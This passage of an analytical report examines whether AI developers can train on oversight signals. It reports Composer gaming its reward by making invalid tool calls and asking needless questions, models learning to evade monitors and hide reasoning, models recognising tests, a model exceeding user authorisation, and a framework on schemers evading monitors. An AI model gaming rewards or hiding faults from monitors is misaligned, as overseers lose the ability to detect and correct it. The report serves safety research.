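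The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers gave it the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, they accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain was mostly in fewer interruptions. For example, a programmer who used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

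Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error.

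Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways in which Composer exploited its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. This is a real case of the bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned can arise when developers leave some runs out of training. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

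In the second exploit, which was harder to see, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward depended partly on the edits it made. Tab's simplified reward shows how this could happen: an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance earns −0.05 on average, while asking a question earns 0. Asking is often right, but Composer had no incentive to stop, and it made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the editing rate and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up model was instead biased against clarifying questions, because users rarely rated them.

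Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results, and that each exploit works like a bug report. Their argument is more convincing for code than for conversation, since a programmer soon notices if an agent stops editing files, whereas many people enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery. But it only covers faults that users notice. An edit with a hidden security flaw could stay in the codebase for months and still count as a success in Composer's reward.

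## Does an oversight signal still work as a check after training on it?

An oversight signal usually becomes a weaker check once a system has trained on it. Training mostly removes the faults that the signal detects, so the signal misses a larger share of the faults that remain. Similarly, students who have studied an exam's answers may well have learned something, but a high score is weaker evidence that they know the rest of the subject.

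### How the catch rate falls

Suppose a system has 100 faults and a check catches 90 of them. Training then removes 80% of the faults the check catches and none of those it misses:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the check catches | 90 | 18 |
| Faults the check misses | 10 | 10 |
| All faults | 100 | 28 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 64% |

The training was worthwhile because it removed 72 faults. But a developer who still assumes a catch rate of 90% would see 18 faults and estimate that 2 more were hidden, when there are actually 10. If training had removed all 90 detectable faults, the check would catch none of the 10 that remained, so its catch rate would be zero.

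More generally, let c be the catch rate before training, a the share of caught faults that training removes, and b the share of missed faults that it removes. The new catch rate is

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

The catch rate stays the same if a = b, which could happen if the faults have a common cause. For example, if the warehouse cart brakes too late everywhere, takeovers near the worker's desk could teach it to brake earlier at the far end too. If training removed half of the missed faults in the table, the catch rate would fall only to 78%. The check can't reveal b, so the developer needs another source of evidence.

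### Held-out checks

A held-out check is an oversight signal that developers keep out of training so they can still use it to test the result. The warehouse could train the cart on the worker's takeovers and use the random audits only for testing.

Held-out takeovers can reveal overfitting, but they aren't enough because they have the same blind spots as those in the training data. A held-out check needs to make different mistakes from the training signal. Suppose a second check catches 60% of the original 100 faults. It should find about 6 of the 10 hidden faults if its misses are unrelated to those of the first check, but it might find only one if it has mostly the same blind spots.

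Developers can also use a check to reject finished models instead of training on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, by Matt MacDermott, illustrates the difference with an example, summarised in the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, which pursue goals the developer doesn't want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Among 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, a passing model's chance of being aligned stays at about 10%.

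That second figure depends on how easily a system can pass the test for the wrong reasons. Rejecting systems that fail can also make the test less reliable over time, because a developer who adjusts the next training run after every failure gradually fits the system to the test by hand.

### An experiment on training against monitors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured how well automated monitors survive training. Their subject was reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the task properly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments where this appeared without any prompting:

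| Environment | What earns reward | How the model cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Code that compiles and passes tests | Overwrites the tests |
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a physician's answer, or, for half the reward, with the patient's wrong guess | Agrees with the patient |
| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality | Adds false facts |

The researchers used two kinds of monitor: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge, which is another language model that reads the model's answers. They ran each set-up ten times.

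In the coding environment, most runs still ended in cheating under the simplest approach, which penalized every answer the monitor flagged. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake but not a random one, so accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work.

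Cheating earned 3.5 points, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. An artificial monitor with 90% accuracy reduced the average reward for cheating to 0.8, which implies a penalty of 3 points for being caught. If the catch rate fell to 64%, as in the earlier example, cheating would earn about 1.6 points on average and again be the better choice.

Wong and colleagues then varied how they applied the monitors:

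| Method | Result in the coding environment |
|---|---|
| Small penalties, or a monitor that rarely flags anything | Cheating continued |
| Larger penalties, or a more sensitive monitor | Less cheating, but a greater risk of weakening the monitor |
| Double-weight penalty in proportion to the monitor's score | 40% of runs collapsed into giving wrong answers |
| Dropping flagged answers from training, using a probe | The probe did not weaken, but the model still cheated in ways it already missed |
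| Dropping flagged answers from training, using a judge | No benefit |

A developer who looks only at a model's answers can miss that a monitor has weakened. The researchers trained one probe on examples of cheating from three earlier training runs and then used it in seven new ones. It suppressed the cheating, but by the end of training its scores were 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when it scored the same answers using the original model's activations.

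Judges kept out of training also became less accurate. In three runs that trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. These estimates are imprecise, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might change the result. Still, the drops are large enough that a developer shouldn't assume a second language model is an independent check.

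More capable judges generally stayed more reliable, even though all the judges were similarly accurate before training. Easier problems also helped, probably because the model could earn more reward without cheating. Without a monitor, all the runs on difficult coding problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on easy ones.

The researchers applied these lessons to the other two environments. They made the monitors more sensitive and the problems easier, chose a more capable judge, and dropped the answers flagged by the probe instead of penalizing them. The table compares each result with training without a monitor:

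| Environment and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction in cheating | 22.4 points less |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points less |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | 9 points less |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points less |

In medical chat, both improved methods reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in performance. The biography probe did much worse, catching only about 30% of the false biographies that emerged during the model's training, compared with 68% of those in its own training data.

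The abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, claims that cheating fell from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 version claims only that some methods reduced cheating to its level before training, which fits the mixed results better. The experiment used one small model. The researchers also already knew about the loopholes, so they could count the monitor's misses more easily than a company looking for unknown faults could.

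### Which signals should developers train on?

OpenAI's 2025 study of reasoning models found that training a model strongly against a monitor of its reasoning could make misconduct harder to detect without eliminating it. Researchers disagree about how far developers should go to avoid this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, opposes training on tools that read a model's thoughts, writing in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in 2025 that developers should train on a model's final output but never on its method or on the techniques they use to inspect that method. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on judgements of outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His position would rule out much of current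 chatbot training, including any that uses human ratings. It would preserve the checks, but developers would need another way to fix the faults they found.

Others would train on some signals and reserve the rest. Bronson Schoen argues that developers need, above all, a held-out detector. In his view, a developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect the model's reasoning and then its activations, but after training on activations there is no deeper level to check. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the monitor experiment, replies that activations can support many checks, and that breaking one needn't break the others. He expects a developer could train against a fixed probe and build a new one afterwards for testing. He is more worried about rebuilding the probe every 100 steps during training, which could make the model hard to probe at all. The fall in the held-out judges' accuracy is a reason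 to test Nanda's expectation before relying on it, although those judges read text, not activations.

A narrower option is to train only on individual cases that someone has confirmed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a similar proposal for faults that a language-model judge detects. The judge describes the fault in specific and general terms, and developers train the model on a principle that covers the whole class. If this works, it removes missed faults along with caught ones, which raises b in the formula above. Having a person confirm each case would also keep the judge's false alarms out of training. But developers still see only the faults the judge flags, and if the principles fix only those cases, its catch rate falls just as it would with a penalty. For a reward hack, developers can often close the loophole instead of training on the judge's verdict. For scheming,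 meaning that a model secretly works against its developers, the essay advises that they should probably not deploy the model.

The essay concludes that developers should probably train on some imperfect signals, and maybe many. Leaving a known fault in place is also a risk, and much of current models' good behaviour comes from training on imperfect judgements. The essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to get past either of two monitors alone, but couldn't use its reasoning to get past both at once. It also cites work by the research group FAR on lie detectors. With one training method, models trained against detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time.

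These results are a good reason not to ban all such training, but they depend on whether the monitors miss the same faults. Two checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same faults. Training on every available check would also leave no held-out check for finding out which is the case.

### Keeping a model's reasoning as a reserved check

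Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this text may contain information that training discourages models from showing in their answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The reasoning becomes less useful for finding such information if developers reward it for looking good.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines recommend withholding the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work during training. This is meant to prevent models from evading chain-of-thought monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend live monitoring for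 misaligned actions, with alerts that can pause a run automatically.

Companies have accidentally broken this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case at OpenAI, where a grader that could see the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at training tasks. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that the affected models' overall monitorability score stayed fairly constant. At Anthropic, a similar mistake exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models.

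Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, enough to remove about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. But a rare change might not show up in an average. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader penalized the model only in those runs. The penalty would then apply to 0.1% of 1.5% of all runs, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Over a very large training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that the accident made the models suppress such statements at perhaps 3%.

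The review also warns against focusing too much on this one rule. A model can inherit uninformative reasoning by training on an earlier model's outputs, and training on answers alone can change how a model reasons. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. However, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. Their measures of these two abilities are imperfect proxies, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

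A reserved check can therefore weaken even if nobody trains on it, so developers have to keep measuring it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and combines monitoring with other safeguards such as sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach.

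## What evidence should justify a stronger use?

Before moving to a stronger use of oversight data, a developer should show that the weaker use improved something training didn't target, and that she can undo the change. She should show both, for example, if the warehouse has so far used the worker's takeovers only for rehearsal and she now wants to subtract 0.2 from the cart's reward for each takeover.

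### Are the records good enough?

Agreement between reviewers shows whether a label has a stable meaning. Say two people independently judge the same 1,000 steps from the cart's log. Each marks 10 steps as dangerous, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 99.0% of the steps, which sounds excellent until one works out that two people who marked 10 steps each at random would agree on 98.02%. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

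κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.9900 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

Half of what each reviewer calls dangerous is therefore disputed, and a penalty would train on those cases too. High agreement would suggest that the definition of danger is clear, but two reviewers watching from the same desk can agree perfectly and still miss the same things.

If a model predicts the feedback, the developer should also check its calibration on fresh cases, collected after the model's training period from the current version of the cart and ideally from a different worker. If the model gave a 20% chance of a takeover at each of 200 steps, about 40 takeovers should have followed, and anything from 29 to 51 is within the usual margin of chance. The developer has to repeat this check, because such models can go out of date as quickly as Meta's reward models did. Passing it shows only that the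 model predicts when the worker takes over, including when she doesn't need to.

### Did the records cause the improvement?

The most direct evidence is a comparison with a run that doesn't use the oversight data. The developer trains a second cart with the same settings and the same amount of experience, but with a penalty of zero. She needs several runs of each kind because training runs differ by chance. OpenAI published no such comparison for its GPT-4o update.

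A second comparison keeps the same number of takeovers but moves them to random moments. If the cart improves just as much, the worker's judgment about when to step in wasn't the reason. With the best expert in Luo and colleagues' experiments, random takeovers halved the score on the pen task but lowered the hopper score much less, so most of the hopper result didn't depend on when the expert stepped in.

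A dose test raises the weight of the data in steps and measures the result at each step. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n sampling shows how the result might change. The curve is R = d(α − βd), where R is the gain in true quality and d is the distance from the starting model. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Stopping halfway to the peak brings 75% of the best possible gain, so a cautious dose gives up fairly little if the curve has this shape.

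The steps should go beyond the dose the developer intends to use, at least in a simulator. In the earlier example with two aisles, a penalty of 0.2 reduced takeovers only by sending the cart where the worker could hardly see it. A developer who stopped testing at 0.1 would not have found this problem, and one who counted only takeovers would have recommended 0.2. If the cart's behavior changes suddenly, someone should check its routes before raising the dose again, although it may just have switched to a safe detour.

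Developers should measure each step with a held-out check, such as the random audits, but the check becomes less reliable if they consult it too often. If a developer tries 20 changes that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Trying a policy on real pallets is costly, so a developer may want to estimate its results from the existing log first. This is off-policy evaluation. The old policy chose some actions more often than the new one would and others less often, so the method reweights each record:

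w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is the outcome of record i.

Suppose the old cart squeezed past the pallet in aisle 7 on 99% of its visits and took the detour on the other 1%, chosen at random. Its log contains 1,000 visits. Of the 990 times it squeezed past, 297 ended in trouble, meaning a jam or a scraped pallet. None of the 10 detours did. The developer wants to know how often a policy that takes the detour 90% of the time would get into trouble.

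| Logged action | Visits | Weight of each visit | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 990 | 0.101 | 10% |
| Detour | 10 | 90 | 90% |

With y = 1 for trouble, the estimate is 297 × 0.101 / 1,000, or 3%. This large apparent improvement on the old policy's 30% depends heavily on ten records, which account for nine tenths of the total weight. If one of those ten detours had met a forklift and ended in trouble, the estimate would be 12%.

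A common warning sign is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size for this log is about 12, so the 1,000 visits provide about as much information as 12 visits by the new policy. If the old cart had taken the detour on 10% of its visits, each detour would have a weight of 9 and the effective sample size would be about 123.

Developers often cap large weights to steady the estimate. Here, capping them at 10 and dividing by the new total weight gives 15%. That is the right answer for a policy that takes the detour half the time, which is not the proposed policy. A learned model of outcomes can also help by borrowing information from similar gaps. Doubly robust estimators combine such a model with the weights, and are right on average if either the model or the logged probabilities are right. If the old policy never took the detour, the log contains no detours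 to weight, so no weighting can help.

Takeovers cause a further difficulty. The cart can log the probability of each action it chose, but the developer has to estimate the probability that the worker would take over. That estimate will be wrong if the worker reacts to something the sensors can't detect, such as a wet floor.

Long sequences make the problem much worse because the weights multiply. If a new language model gives each token of a 200-token answer 5% more probability than the old one did, the answer gets a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Off-policy evaluation therefore suits single choices, such as whether to show a suggestion, much better than whole conversations.

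### Changing behaviour only where the data suffice

Safe policy improvement applies the same caution to training. One version, which Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes published in 2019, counts how often the log contains each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. It can redistribute the remaining probability among the actions with enough data.

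With a threshold of 50, the cart would keep taking the detour on only 1% of its visits to aisle 7. It could switch completely at a gap where it had squeezed past 600 times and taken the detour 400 times. This caution could keep the cart from an action that really is better, because at 1% exploration it would need about 5,000 visits to aisle 7 to collect 50 detours, compared with about 500 at 10%.

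Another version switches to the new policy only if a pessimistic estimate of its results is better than the old policy's results. If ten detours produce no trouble, the true rate of trouble on detours could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, which would give the new policy an overall rate of about 26%. That is just low enough to pass against the old policy's 30%. With one bad detour in the ten, the upper limit on the new policy's overall rate would be about 38%, and it would fail.

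"Safe" here refers only to the outcome in the log. If that outcome were a thumbs-up, either version could count as safe while making a chatbot more flattering.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Some failures are too serious to wait for. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

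p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A few failures raise the number:

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a lucky streak. The trials also have to resemble real use, since driving past one pallet 3,000 times gives little evidence about other pallets.

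A trial counts as clean only if reviewers would have noticed a failure. If they catch a share c of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n apparently clean trials becomes 3/(cn). With the worker's recall of 50%, 3,000 apparently clean trips would show only that the rate is below 0.2%.

Another problem is that a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI suggests tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress.

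The bound applies to one version of the system. A company that releases a new version every few hours, as Cursor does, would need either 3,000 checked trials for each version or a separate argument that the updates are too small to matter. A limit of 0.1% may also be far too high, since it would allow 400,000 failures a day on a product with 400 million daily requests.

### A small trial and a tested way back

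A test on a small share of traffic shows how people and surroundings respond to the change, but it is bad at finding rare effects. A developer would need about 47,000 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. An average can also hide harm to a small minority of users, as the simulated chatbots that targeted 2% of users showed, so she should compare results across different kinds of users.

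Carts in a warehouse also affect each other. One cart of twenty may do well in a trial because it has the back aisle to itself, but if all twenty follow, they may block the aisle. The developer should therefore expand the trial in stages and decide in advance what result would stop it. A trial can also mislead if it uses a poor measure of success. The GPT-4o update, for example, passed its A/B test because users seemed to like the model.

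The developer should separately test whether the change can be reversed. For the cart, this would mean restoring the old policy, running it on a fixed set of simulated trips and checking that its results match the old ones. The developer should also keep the old reward and training data, because a policy that later trains on experience from the penalised cart could pick up the same habits again. Recording which examples shaped each version makes it easier to find what else needs to be removed.

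How much harm a bad change does before someone reverses it depends on how long it takes both to notice the problem and to stop it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. A later system, the "Control Room", can stop further model output in research work within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't have to build its own off switch. Stopping output quickly limits the damage but doesn't undo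 what a model has learned.

### Rules that already ask for such evidence

The most detailed rules come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks, individually and together. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

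Several of the 2024 recommendations would suit a cart or a chatbot just as well:

| Recommendation | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Set the acceptance criteria in advance | Choosing whichever measure happened to improve |
| Keep test data away from the people who develop the system | Fitting the system to the test |
| Compare each new version with both the original and the last version | Slow decline over many updates |
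| Check that a gain in one area doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another | Trading missed cases for false alarms |
| Record a failed change and don't release it | Explaining failures away |
| Monitor safety and performance after each update | Problems that appear only in use |

The comparison with the original matters most for systems that update often. If each update may lose up to 1 point against the last version, ten acceptable updates can lose 10 points. The guidance also allows a second test after a failure, but only if the cause is unrelated to the plan. It includes questions about how the clinicians who supply the correct answers resolve disagreements, and whether their errors tend to coincide with the device's. Shared errors would make a device trained on those clinicians' answers look more accurate than it is.

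The guidance isn't legally binding, although manufacturers must follow legal requirements for an authorised plan. Manufacturers propose and justify their own acceptance criteria, so the guidance gives developers elsewhere a good procedure but no numerical criteria.

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act is broader and vaguer. It covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against such feedback loops. Oversight data can easily create such a loop. If recruiters mostly approve the candidates that a hiring tool ranks first, retraining on their approvals will strengthen any bias in the ranking. The article doesn't prescribe a test. It also doesn't apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending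 law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for the training process itself. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

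*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes how the review should work. One person who did not write the safety case writes a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by removing parts of the training or by resampling. This applies the comparison run described earlier in this section after the incident.

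The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. But by November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. In August it had held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence of aligned behaviour from smaller runs. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about its own actions and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. That decision came from a comparison with the last version, like the FDA's.

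Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises the list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The same rule makes sense for the cart, because a dangerous move is evidence about the policy even if the worker prevented it.

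Systems that keep learning need an additional argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) separates three claims: that the trained system makes few enough mistakes, that its error rate won't drift past a set limit during online training, and that errors at that limit can't cause an unacceptable outcome. Three thousand clean trials can support the first claim, but they don't show whether the error rate will drift, and a limit of 0.1% is too high if one failure in a thousand would be a disaster.

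### Weighing training against concealment

Some oversight signals come from monitors for scheming. Training on such a signal could make a model honest or teach it to hide its scheming. A published framework for deciding whether to train on the signal sorts the models that training might produce into three groups: aligned models, weak schemers that the monitor detects, and strong schemers that evade it. P_A, P_W and P_S are the respective probabilities of getting a model from each group before training on the signal.

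Suppose training removes every weak schemer and has no other effect. The probability of a strong schemer then rises to

P_S / (P_A + P_S)

If P_A is 0.3, P_W is 0.6 and P_S is 0.1, the probability of a strong schemer rises from 10% to 25%, and the probability of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%.

Training might also favour aligned models over strong schemers, for instance because honesty generalises. The framework measures this by R, the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training divided by the same ratio before. Training leaves the probability of a strong schemer no higher than before only if

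R ≥ 1 + P_W/P_A

In the example, R has to be at least 3:

| R | Aligned after training | Strong schemer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 95% | 5% |

Surprisingly, the condition implies that a developer should be more cautious the more often the monitor detects scheming across separately trained models. If only 10% of models were weak schemers and 80% were aligned, an R of 1.125 would be enough. More detections provide more examples to train on, but they also mean that more models could become strong schemers instead of aligned ones.

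The formula depends on assumptions that are hard to check. It treats the monitor's training pressure as a perfect filter and the groups as sharply separate. It also assumes that the developer can only train on the flagged examples or leave them alone, although she might prefer to find out why the model schemes and fix the training process. The most serious problem is that nobody knows R. A developer could estimate it by training against some monitors and testing with others whose errors are unrelated, but critics of the framework doubt that enough unrelated monitors exist. They also object that training against a monitor spoils it as a measuring tool, and that institutions have an incentive to declare success. The reply to these critics is that some failures, such as a model deliberately underperforming, are frequent and individually minor, and leaving them in place also does harm.

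The condition also counts only strong schemers. With R = 1, the probability of any schemer, weak or strong, falls from 70% to 25%. A developer about to give a model so much power that even a weak schemer would be catastrophic could reasonably train on the signal, a case the framework allows for. A developer with good safeguards against weak schemers but none against strong ones should usually not train on it. The formula is most useful for making people state which situation they think they are in.

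### Evidence for each use

The table below is this report's own synthesis. Most of its tests have precedents in published experiments. Jaderberg and colleagues compared agents with and without extra prediction tasks, Knox and Stone varied β, Meta varied the weight on predicted hearts, Luo and colleagues tried random takeovers, and Wong and colleagues used judges kept out of training. The requirements for held-out data, criteria set in advance and comparison with earlier versions follow the FDA's guidance. How much evidence each use needs is a judgment, as are most of the signs to step back. Two of those signs are based on practice. Cursor changed Composer's reward after it noticed the agent making fewer edits, and Meta capped its reward model's win rate at 65% after a failed release.

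| Use | Main failure | Test that would reveal it | Evidence to ask for | Sign to step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Memorises a few takeovers or exaggerates danger | Compare errors on rehearsed and held-out takeovers | Better audited results than uniform replay over several runs | Held-out errors rise while rehearsed errors fall |
| Predicting the overseer | Learns when people watch instead of what is dangerous | Try the predictor on another worker and on audited steps | Calibration on fresh cases, and no loss on the main task compared with λ = 0 | Few alarms where audits find many missed dangers |
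| Steering choices | Bad advice overrides good value estimates | Vary β, including zero | Better audited results at several values of β, and a drill that restores the old behaviour | More overridden choices without better results |
| Adding to the reward | Seeks approval or avoids being watched | Dose test that tracks audited dangers and routes | A comparison run, a held-out check, a small trial and a tested rollback | Takeovers fall but audited dangers don't |
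| Replacing the reward | Earns a good score without doing the task | Random takeovers, and a count of completed tasks | All the evidence for adding to the reward, plus enough clean trials for the failure rate people can accept | The score rises while completed tasks or edits fall |
| Copying corrections | Repeats hurried, mistaken or planted corrections | Blind review of a sample, and trials without human help | Reviewers prefer the corrections to the system's own actions, and a small trial succeeds | One person's habits or one group's claims appear in the system's behaviour |
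| Penalising what a monitor flags | Hides the fault | Monitors with different blind spots, kept out of training | A reasoned estimate of R, and audits of unflagged cases | Flags fall but other checks find as many faults as before |
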